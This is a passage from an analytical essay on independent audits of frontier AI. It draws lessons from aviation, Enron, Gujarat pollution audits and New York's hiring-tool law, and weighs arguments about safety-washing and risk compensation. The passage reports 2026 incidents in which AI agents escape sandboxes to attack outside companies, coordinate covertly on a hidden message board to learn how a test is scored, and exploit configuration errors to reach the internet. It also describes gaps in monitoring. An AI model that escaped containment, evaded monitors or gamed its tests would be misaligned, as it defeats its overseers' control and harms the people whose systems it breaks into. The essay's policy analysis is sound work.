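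The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX or grounded it after the first crash. But its officials relied on Boeing to tell them when the design had changed, and they hesitated even after they had evidence of the danger. The authority to stop a product is much less useful when the regulator depends on the manufacturer to explain what the product does. This matters for Amodei's proposal, which is modeled on the FAA.

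### Deliberate fraud

Auditors do even worse when managers try to deceive them. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist, although EY had approved its accounts for years. Journalists had raised doubts long before the auditors did. In a 2024 survey of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 43% of frauds and outside audits only 3%. These figures leave out frauds that audits deterred, but they support protecting employees who report problems. After Enron, Congress created an oversight body for auditors but rejected mandatory rotation of audit firms, even though three former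 heads of the financial regulator had testified in favour of it.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

The closest precedent for compulsory AI audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

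The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor result as long as it publishes that result. Other discrimination laws still apply, but this one relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to respond to the figures.

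Very few employers published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can avoid the audit, and an outsider can't easily check how the two were weighted. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, reported that the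 law had initially covered most hiring tools but that drafters narrowed it at a late stage.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection agency relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

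Fines ran up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost an employer $547,500. But an employer with only a 1% chance of being caught would expect to pay at most $5,475, and might find it cheaper to skip the audit. As in Gujarat, a second check, here by the Comptroller, showed how weak the first one was. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and live demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

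Large developers should find it hard to claim that frontier AI laws don't apply to them, because the laws cover a handful of well-known companies, mostly identified by revenue and training computation. A weak regulator is a more realistic concern. If officials receive the Illinois audits from 2028 but lack the staff to question them, they could miss faults as New York's officials did.

### Where outside checks have worked

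Aviation also has one of the most successful forms of outside scrutiny, the accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and the FAA. It doesn't need their permission to investigate, and it takes no money from those it investigates. Manufacturers provide technical help but don't write the conclusions. Aircraft carry recorders designed to survive a crash, so investigators usually have detailed evidence even when the crew has died.

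The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, which makes them difficult to ignore quietly. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report near misses, with some protection from penalties, so the industry can learn about dangers before a crash.

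Flying has become much safer over the same decades, although better engines, training and air traffic control also helped. In AI, by contrast, OpenAI itself decided whether outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL Solutions, succeeded even though the companies it tests pay for the work. It began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted accurate tests because they paid for the fires that faulty products caused. Many shops, employers and officials enforcing local building codes came to expect its safety mark, so a manufacturer could lose sales without it. Inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the products still match the sample that passed. Having companies pay for their own tests is therefore less harmful when powerful customers bear the cost of a bad test, although nobody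 has tested this model in a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The best-supported reforms are also among the easiest to copy. A common fund could pay AI auditors, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, whereas the Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. If there were only four qualified evaluators, a developer would know who might come next and could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

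There are also few clients. An audit firm that worked for two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord could lose half its income from this work by upsetting one of them. Duflo and colleagues note that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight, though in theory a small market could make a good reputation more valuable. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That fits frontier AI, where an auditor might spend months learning a company's internal code. A fixed term of two or three years, with no extension, would give the auditor time to learn but no reason to seek renewal.

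Re-checking an audit could be easier in AI than in Gujarat in one respect. Wastewater changes from hour to hour, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat the first team's tests months later. This would expose careless or dishonest auditors. However, the engineers in Gujarat could measure the true level of pollution with instruments. No such instrument exists for a model's hidden abilities, so both teams could honestly report the same misleading pass. The rating agencies had a similar problem when they shared a mistaken view of house prices.

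Audits designed for products that change slowly would need major changes to suit AI. The safety mark on a lamp can stay valid for years if the factory keeps making the same lamp. Even in aviation, regulators missed a dangerous change to one piece of software, and AI developers change their systems far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep audits of slower-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. This approach would help only if auditors could detect changes themselves, rather than waiting for developers to report them as the FAA waited for Boeing.

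Lessons from other industries are hardest to apply to rare, very large harms. In Gujarat, a second reading could expose a false report within weeks. But suppose a lenient AI auditor approves a system with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The auditor could win clients from stricter competitors throughout that time, so concern for its reputation would do little to restrain it.

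Accident investigation has the same limit. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied many crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. Nobody should plan to learn about AI catastrophes this way. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, but California's law requires developers to report few incidents in which nobody was hurt. Insurers would also struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require audits when governments themselves buy AI systems. Those measures could create the kind of demand that helped Underwriters Laboratories, though probably more for checks on common failures than on catastrophes.

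Most AI laws also lack penalties like those in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants there reduced their pollution when honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. In Illinois, no state agency will be able to stop a model, however serious a breach the auditor reports.

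## Do audits make risky systems look safer than they are?

Even if no regulator acts on an audit, customers, investors and legislators may take it as a sign that the system is safe, and a developer may publicise it for that reason. Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses safety work to make its products or practices look safer than they are. Audits can have this effect, but nobody appears to have measured how often audits of frontier AI do.

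The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. AI safety writers adapted the word in the early 2020s. The charge is harder to prove against an AI company than against a hotel. An inspector can measure a hotel's water use, but experts still disagree about what makes a frontier model safe, so they may also disagree about whether a particular programme is safety-washing.

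Apollo Research, itself an auditor, wrote in its early plan that audits could do more harm than good by creating false confidence. It said people might overestimate how much a test can show, or a developer might deliberately use an audit to make a risky system look safe. Apollo expected careful communication, better tests and the licensing of auditors to keep the problem small.

### Alfour's case against evaluators

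The harshest version of the charge is Gabriel Alfour's 2026 LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*. Alfour advises ControlAI and co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he had already complained that policy organisations worry about respectability while most policymakers have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. In the later post, he accuses evaluators of making this worse.

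Apollo's early plan assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist. Without them, he thinks evaluations have little value and draw money and attention away from the campaign for binding rules. He says he knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed.

The law has since moved towards Apollo's first assumption, because Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. The second is still mostly unmet, since no American state law requires anyone to hold back a model after a bad audit. Alfour's claim about money and attention is weaker, because he gives no evidence that donors would otherwise have paid for campaigns. He also recommends that they fund ControlAI instead, so he is competing for that money.

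Several people who replied to Alfour's post argued, against him, that auditing organisations have to come before compulsory audits, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. An earlier version of SB 53 put compulsory audits off until 2030 for this reason. One commenter compared AI with medicines. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress made manufacturers prove that new drugs worked, and it could give the job of checking this to an agency that already existed.

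The same commenter said that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, but added "as far as I'm aware" and gave no example. That may be true, but in the clearest recent case, the hackings of summer 2026, which were accidents rather than audit findings, led Governor Newsom to issue his September order.

Alfour's second complaint is that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. He therefore thinks developers should have to prove their research will not kill everyone before they continue. He argues that evaluators instead let development proceed until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. Even the UK AI Security Institute says its aim is "not to designate any system as 'safe.'"

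But the burden falls on the public because of the law, not because of evaluators. As the commenter pointed out, a company in a common-law country may generally do what no law forbids, so people who want a restriction have to persuade legislators to pass one. Developers would have had the same freedom if METR and Apollo had never existed. Alfour could still be right that evaluations make this arrangement look more responsible than it is. His standard would stop most frontier development for now, since current tests cannot show that a model is safe, and he would welcome that.

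Finally, he questions evaluators' independence. They depend on developers for access, and many of their staff have worked at those companies. METR's chief executive, a former OpenAI and DeepMind employee, once told an interviewer that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight". Confidentiality agreements had left METR with no formal authority to alert anyone. Insiders have also told Alfour that they would lose their access if they voiced criticism publicly. People outside the field hear evaluators called "independent" without knowing any of this, and they may assume that an evaluator who isn't raising an alarm sees no reason to.

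Some of his evidence here is thin. He counts how often evaluators' websites mention "extinction" and finds no results for the UK institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. But this count misses other warnings, such as the reference to "a global catastrophe" in the METR mission statement that he quotes. His point about access is much stronger, because OpenAI controlled the terms of its November assessments.

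### A market for verifiers

Others want to make outside checks more independent instead of abandoning them. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for licensed independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped to develop it.

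Freedman and Hadfield's main example is a set of break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found the break-ins months later, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own records. Freedman and Hadfield say no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins if Anthropic had kept quiet. Their argument fits the OpenAI case less well, because Hugging Face's security team had spotted suspicious activity itself.

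Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Freedman and Hadfield want these verifiers to conduct adequacy audits, which judge whether a company's safety framework actually keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. They also expect a market for verification to attract engineers and security researchers, and eventually to give insurers enough evidence to price AI risks.

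In *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, Freedman had earlier called federal legislation unrealistic and hoped that a state would try the idea first. Connecticut has now done so. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state's new AI law sets up a pilot in which officials may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

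Verification is voluntary in Fathom's model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies would seek it to earn "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. Critics worry about that signal because it is valuable to a company whether or not it is accurate.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that if developers choose their verifiers, verifiers will win business by being fast and cheap while meeting the minimum standard. Rating agencies behaved this way before 2008, even though the government had certified them too. Scholl, a policy analyst with a doctorate on the economics of AI, was responding to an earlier article in which Freedman said that verifiers could separate technical facts from political choices.

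Customers won't necessarily push developers to choose strict verifiers. Someone buying a building wants it to meet strict fire rules because they could lose the building. Scholl suggests that some AI customers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier and see it as focused on useful features, since harm from the model could fall mostly on other people. He also doubts that penalties will keep verifiers honest, and points out that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000.

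Gujarat assigned its pollution auditors at random and still paid more to the accurate ones, so auditors can compete on quality without competing for clients. Scholl's objection that a government assigning AI verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests therefore seems too pessimistic. AI verifiers would be harder to reward for accuracy, since nobody can measure a model's hidden abilities directly. But a regulator could still pay them for finding serious flaws that another team confirmed, a scheme Scholl doesn't consider.

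### When people read too much into a pass

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for two days and accurately reports finding no sign that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A journalist shortens this to "independent experts found the model safe", and a customer assumes that the finding also covers the version released three months later. The customer is now much more confident than the evidence allows. As the earlier calculation showed, a pass on a weak test may lower the probability of danger only from 20% to 14%.

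Even a careful statement can reassure people too much. A commenter on Alfour's post gave the example of telling people that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. People who don't follow AI closely may miss the word "yet" and conclude that the whole subject is less urgent than they thought, even if the next model will be able to cause that catastrophe.

Audits probably change what people believe. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which audited claims seemed more credible than self-reported ones. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both self-assessment by companies and direct testing by the government. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, a 2025 interview study of AI labels, labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option. But audited claims should be more credible if the audits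 are good. To show that people trust audits too much, researchers would have to compare people's trust in a system with how safe it really was.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper about automated investment advice, reviews some of the research on whether labels increase trust, which has mixed results. Security seals on shopping websites increased customers' trust, while a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. Another study suggested that labels raise trust in systems that seem untrustworthy, but not in systems that already seem trustworthy enough. If audits work the same way, the developers the public trusts least would benefit most from them and would have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor.

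Experienced readers may also learn to discount bad audits, as Gujarat's regulator did, though investors went on trusting mortgage ratings until house prices fell.

Auditors can address this by stating what they did not test, as Transluce promised to do when it said it would say publicly what OpenAI refused to show it. But warnings can change what people say about a system without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that it was an AI, and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without a description of the possible effects.

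The plain notice made no detectable difference. The warning about sycophancy lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Both effects are small. At 0.18, a random person who saw the warning would have less moral trust in the chatbot than a random person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

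An official reading an audit report is in a different position from someone chatting about a quarrel with a friend, and may study the limitations closely. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a paragraph of caveats will offset the main result. An auditor would probably do better to put the main limitation in the same sentence as the result, where a journalist is less likely to drop it.

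### When a check replaces a stronger measure

Voluntary action by companies can reduce demand for laws. This is the best-supported part of the critics' case, although the evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

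The programmes varied in whether companies promised containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and in whether all or half of the companies in the industry took part. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict rules, especially when every company joined.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulated political contests based on these results. Supporters of strict regulation came out ahead in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4% when it adopted a demanding one. A weak programme therefore gave companies most of the political benefit of a demanding one, as long as the whole industry took part.

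The White House Accord, with its six signatories and no penalties, looks uncomfortably like the weak, industry-wide programme in the experiments. However, those experiments tested promises to change a product rather than audits. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on whether telling people that an outside auditor has examined a frontier developer changes their support for regulation, though it would be cheap to do.

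There is weaker evidence from a survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), in which people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of regulation. The link between trust and support for stronger regulation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was, which suggests that trust reduces support mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. An audit that raised trust might therefore lower support for strict rules. The survey can't establish this, because people who already dislike regulation may be more likely to trust companies.

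Audits can also make AI systems look riskier. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), studies show that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn about specific risks. Auditors can report such risks, for example that a company's agents can evade its monitoring. Apollo Research says that an audit requirement itself signals to the public that a technology may be dangerous.

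The effect on politics therefore depends on which findings reach the public. Developers have much more control over this than critics of the industry do. OpenAI, for example, limits what its assessors may publish. If a developer can publicise good results and delay or remove bad ones, the published findings will tend to be more reassuring than the full set, even if every auditor is honest.

Events in 2026 don't show that outside checks have stopped legislation. Seven weeks after the Accord, California published its plan for much stricter rules. The summer's break-ins had already alarmed politicians, and the promise of voluntary audits might have worked better in a year with less bad news. Malhotra thinks that because people pay so little attention to what a voluntary programme achieves, it may be more important for third parties to audit companies and tell the public what they find. Alfour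 would probably dislike that conclusion.

### Compliance on paper

A company can satisfy an auditor without changing much about its work. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt the departments and procedures that society expects of them, then keep these separate from what staff do each day. They called this decoupling. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls because the work itself is harder to inspect, so the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit.

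At a frontier developer, decoupling might mean that the safety framework requires a committee to review every large training run, but engineers start each run on schedule and the committee approves it at its next meeting. An auditor who asks for the minutes will find a complete set, and will have to compare their dates with the logs from the chips to see that every run began before the committee approved it.

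This can happen without any company intending to deceive. The committee's members may be busy, and engineers may treat its approval as a formality because the committee has never refused. Each audit then adds paperwork, and staff who might have looked for new dangers instead prepare evidence about known ones.

Direct evidence from frontier AI is scarce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward. Overall scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%, and the average for public reporting, one of the eight commitments, was 64%. These scores can't identify decoupling, because a low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't document its work, and a high score may reflect good documentation of work that changed little.

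An outsider would usually need internal access to tell whether a company's compliance is real. METR and Redwood found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that OpenAI may not have known about, so the case doesn't prove decoupling. But an auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had a monitoring system would have passed it. Audits that rely on paperwork can encourage companies to comply in form only, and auditing logs and code is one of the few ways to detect this.

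### When passing increases use

An audit can make a product safer and still lead to more harm if it persuades people to use the product more. Apollo Research listed wider use among the benefits of auditing, because people who trust AI more will do more with it.

Suppose people use a model 10 million times a year and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 10. An audit leads the developer to fix some faults, which cuts the risk per use by 20%. Customers hear that the model passed, and use grows by 50% to 15 million. The expected number of accidents is now

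15 million × 0.8 in a million = 12.

Each use is safer than before, but expected harm has risen by 20%. In general, if an audit cuts the risk per use by a fraction *a* and increases use by a fraction *g*, harm is multiplied by (1 − *a*)(1 + *g*). It stays the same when

*g* = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

| Cut in risk per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any growth increases harm |
| 5% | About 5% |
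| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

An audit can therefore easily backfire if it barely improves the system, but its benefit is very hard to cancel out if it removes most of the risk. The worst case is an audit that improves the product's reputation without making the product any safer.

The formula counts only growth that the audit caused and ignores where the new users came from. If the extra 5 million uses had previously gone to an unaudited rival as risky as the product was before its audit, expected accidents across both products would have fallen by 20%, from 15 to 12. Extra use also brings benefits, and society may reasonably accept a few more accidents to get them. That argument is much less persuasive if one of the accidents could be a catastrophe.

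The formula also doesn't fit well when a model escapes from its developer's computers, because that could happen before the model has any customers. But an audit could still lead the developer to take more risks in what it builds, an effect economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Philip Trammell applies the idea to a single AI developer. The developer chooses a level of capability, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gains *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers a world without the AI than a catastrophe. It chooses *C* to maximise

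*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

and the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, provided that *S* is larger than *k*.

If *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, in arbitrary units, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 61%. If safety work doubles to *S* = 4, the developer chooses *C* = 3 and the chance falls to about 47%. The extra safety work increases the danger because the developer more than offsets it by building something more capable. If *k* were zero, the chance would stay at about 37% however much safety work anyone did.

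False assurance is even worse than the earlier case, where the developer's confidence was backed by real safeguards. Suppose safety work remains at 2, but an audit convinces the developer that it has reached 4. The developer then chooses *C* = 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops to about 22%.

These results depend heavily on the formula, and Trammell says he doesn't know whether the effect is large for AI. The effect occurs only if a developer is holding back because of the danger. One reader replied that AI companies were not holding back much in 2024, and a company that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to a reassuring audit by speeding up. If developers start to slow down for safety reasons, as Amodei urged in September 2026, a reassuring audit would become more dangerous in this respect.

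No study appears to have measured whether auditing a frontier AI system increases its use or leads its developer to build more capable systems. Trammell gives a possible example of this kind of effect from outside auditing. The training that makes chatbots more reliable may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones. He concludes that, from this point of view, the best safety improvements are those whose effectiveness people underestimate. An auditor could act on this by playing down its own work, but it would then find it harder to sell audits.

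## Have outside rules or findings changed what was built or released?

Outside pressure changed some decisions in 2026. A US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and outside researchers found flaws that OpenAI says it fixed. But no outside evaluation is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release by itself. Developers chose nearly all of the year's pauses themselves, after accidents or their own tests.

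Early in the year, Alfour wrote in *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* that he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. He was describing groups that test new systems before deployment and publish their findings. By that definition, his claim still seems to hold in early December. The definition excludes governments, courts and researchers who work inside a developer, and they account for most of what outsiders achieved during the year.

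| Case in 2026 | Who acted | Main cause | Legal power | Stage | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos withheld, April | Anthropic | The model's skill at cyberattack | None | Release | Scaled-back Fable 5 released in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disabled, June | US government, then Anthropic | Government order | Export controls | After release | Upgraded Fable 5.1 released on 1 September |
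| Code and internet tools suspended, July | OpenAI | Incident | None | Internal research | Work returned case by case |
| Reinforcement learning paused, August | OpenAI | Incident and internal test | None directly | Training | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Riskier training environments paused, summer | Anthropic | Probably incidents | None | Training and testing | Several weeks |
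| Monitoring flaws reported, summer | METR and Redwood Research | Outside finding | None | Internal use | No stoppage; OpenAI says it patched the flaws |
| Most capable models paused, September | OpenAI | Incident | None | Training and internal use | 11 days; both resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Internal test | None | Release | Planned October release dropped |
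| EU enforcement powers, from 2 August | European Commission | Not applicable | EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | No known link to any stoppage above |
| Lawsuit, 16 November | California | Incidents | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Testing and development | Pending |

### An order from Washington

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of what it could do in a cyberattack. It later offered the public a scaled-back version, Fable 5. Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, which forced Anthropic to disable both.

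Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, but they can also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Online services rarely know their customers' nationalities, which may be why a rule about foreigners led Anthropic to disable the models altogether.

This is the year's clearest example of outsiders halting a frontier model, and they did it using trade law. The executive order on AI had given officials only voluntary reviews. The example comes from Miotti, a campaigner whose organisation Alfour advises and who thinks such measures fall far short.

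Miotti doesn't say which finding, if any, prompted the export order, but he links the executive order to evidence about Mythos. The head of the National Security Agency had confirmed that the model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, presumably in an authorised test. If Miotti is right, an outside finding led to a rule, though developers could ignore it.

The export order restricted who could use two existing models, so it didn't directly stop Anthropic from training another. It could still have slowed research if it kept foreign employees away from the models. Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Anthropic had published the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the public went without a Fable model for at most twelve weeks.

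### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of the later pauses stemmed from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Hundreds of agents, copies of the models working without human direction, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

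OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, emphasizes this in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit. The warning came from outside OpenAI, but not from an auditor or a regulator.

OpenAI's staff told a security conference on 5 August that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand through a message board that employees didn't know about. METR, an outside investigator, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored and much less to steal the answers.

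That report gave the public a better explanation than OpenAI had offered by then. But it appeared eight days after OpenAI announced its August pause, so its publication can't have caused the pause. The investigators may have influenced OpenAI privately beforehand.

### What OpenAI paused in August

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet immediately after the break-in. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest of the work one task at a time.

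OpenAI then had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (the highest level in its safety framework) in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

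On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after the outside investigators published. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be critically dangerous. As far as outsiders can tell, the finding therefore changed the conditions of Astra's development and release much more than it changed the date.

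Some of the changes could last longer than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, monitored work that once took ten weeks would take twelve. OpenAI can buy more chips, and the monitoring doesn't cover all of its work. But the monitoring will need the extra computation for as long as it continues, so over a year it could delay research by more than two weeks.

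The new procedure also sets a deadline for pausing. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity would then stop about an hour after detection, whereas the Hugging Face attack lasted two and a half days. This comparison only holds if the system detects the problem, and OpenAI alone decides whether its staff follow the procedure.

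### How much credit the law deserves

OpenAI's decision about Astra was not purely voluntary. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to hold back development until it had suitable safeguards. A defender of SB 53 could fairly say that the law had turned this promise into a legal duty and that OpenAI complied.

SB 53 probably gave OpenAI little additional reason to pause. OpenAI had adopted its framework before the law existed and doesn't mention the law in its August account of the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, while the largest fine for a violation would have been $1 million. OpenAI was willing to accept that expense and the delays to its research, so it had stronger reasons than avoiding the fine.

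Outside testing did not clearly trigger the decision either. OpenAI based its conclusion on internal evaluations and "expert assessments". If some of those experts were outsiders, they share the credit, but OpenAI put its own tests first, and no outsider had the power to insist on a pause.

### Anthropic's pause and the risks of testing

Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, according to its 31 August announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause looks like a response to the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, though the company was also watching what had happened at OpenAI.

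The halt to evaluations complicates the argument for more testing, because outside testers can cause the kind of harm they are supposed to help prevent. A contractor's mistake made Anthropic's break-ins possible, and in a similar accident, a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up its environment wrongly, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

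Outside testing can still be a good idea, since OpenAI's own environment failed too. But any rule requiring dangerous capability tests should also set security standards for the people who run them. Without such standards, a developer can respond to an accident by reducing outside scrutiny, as Anthropic did for a time.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more of its most advanced work. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

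During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and tightened its network restrictions. It reported that agents could not easily exploit any route to the internet without its monitors noticing.

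The exercise produced improvements, including the repair of a data compression tool that many other companies use. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided when the results were good enough to resume. Something that is not "easy to exploit" may still be exploitable, and the agents that pass this test may be less capable than the ones OpenAI trains next.

Outsiders could not tell that the pause had ended until OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). An embedded evaluator with access to the company's training records could have confirmed the start and end of the pause at the time.

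### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had authorised, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. No law or outside auditor had forced OpenAI to act on the result.

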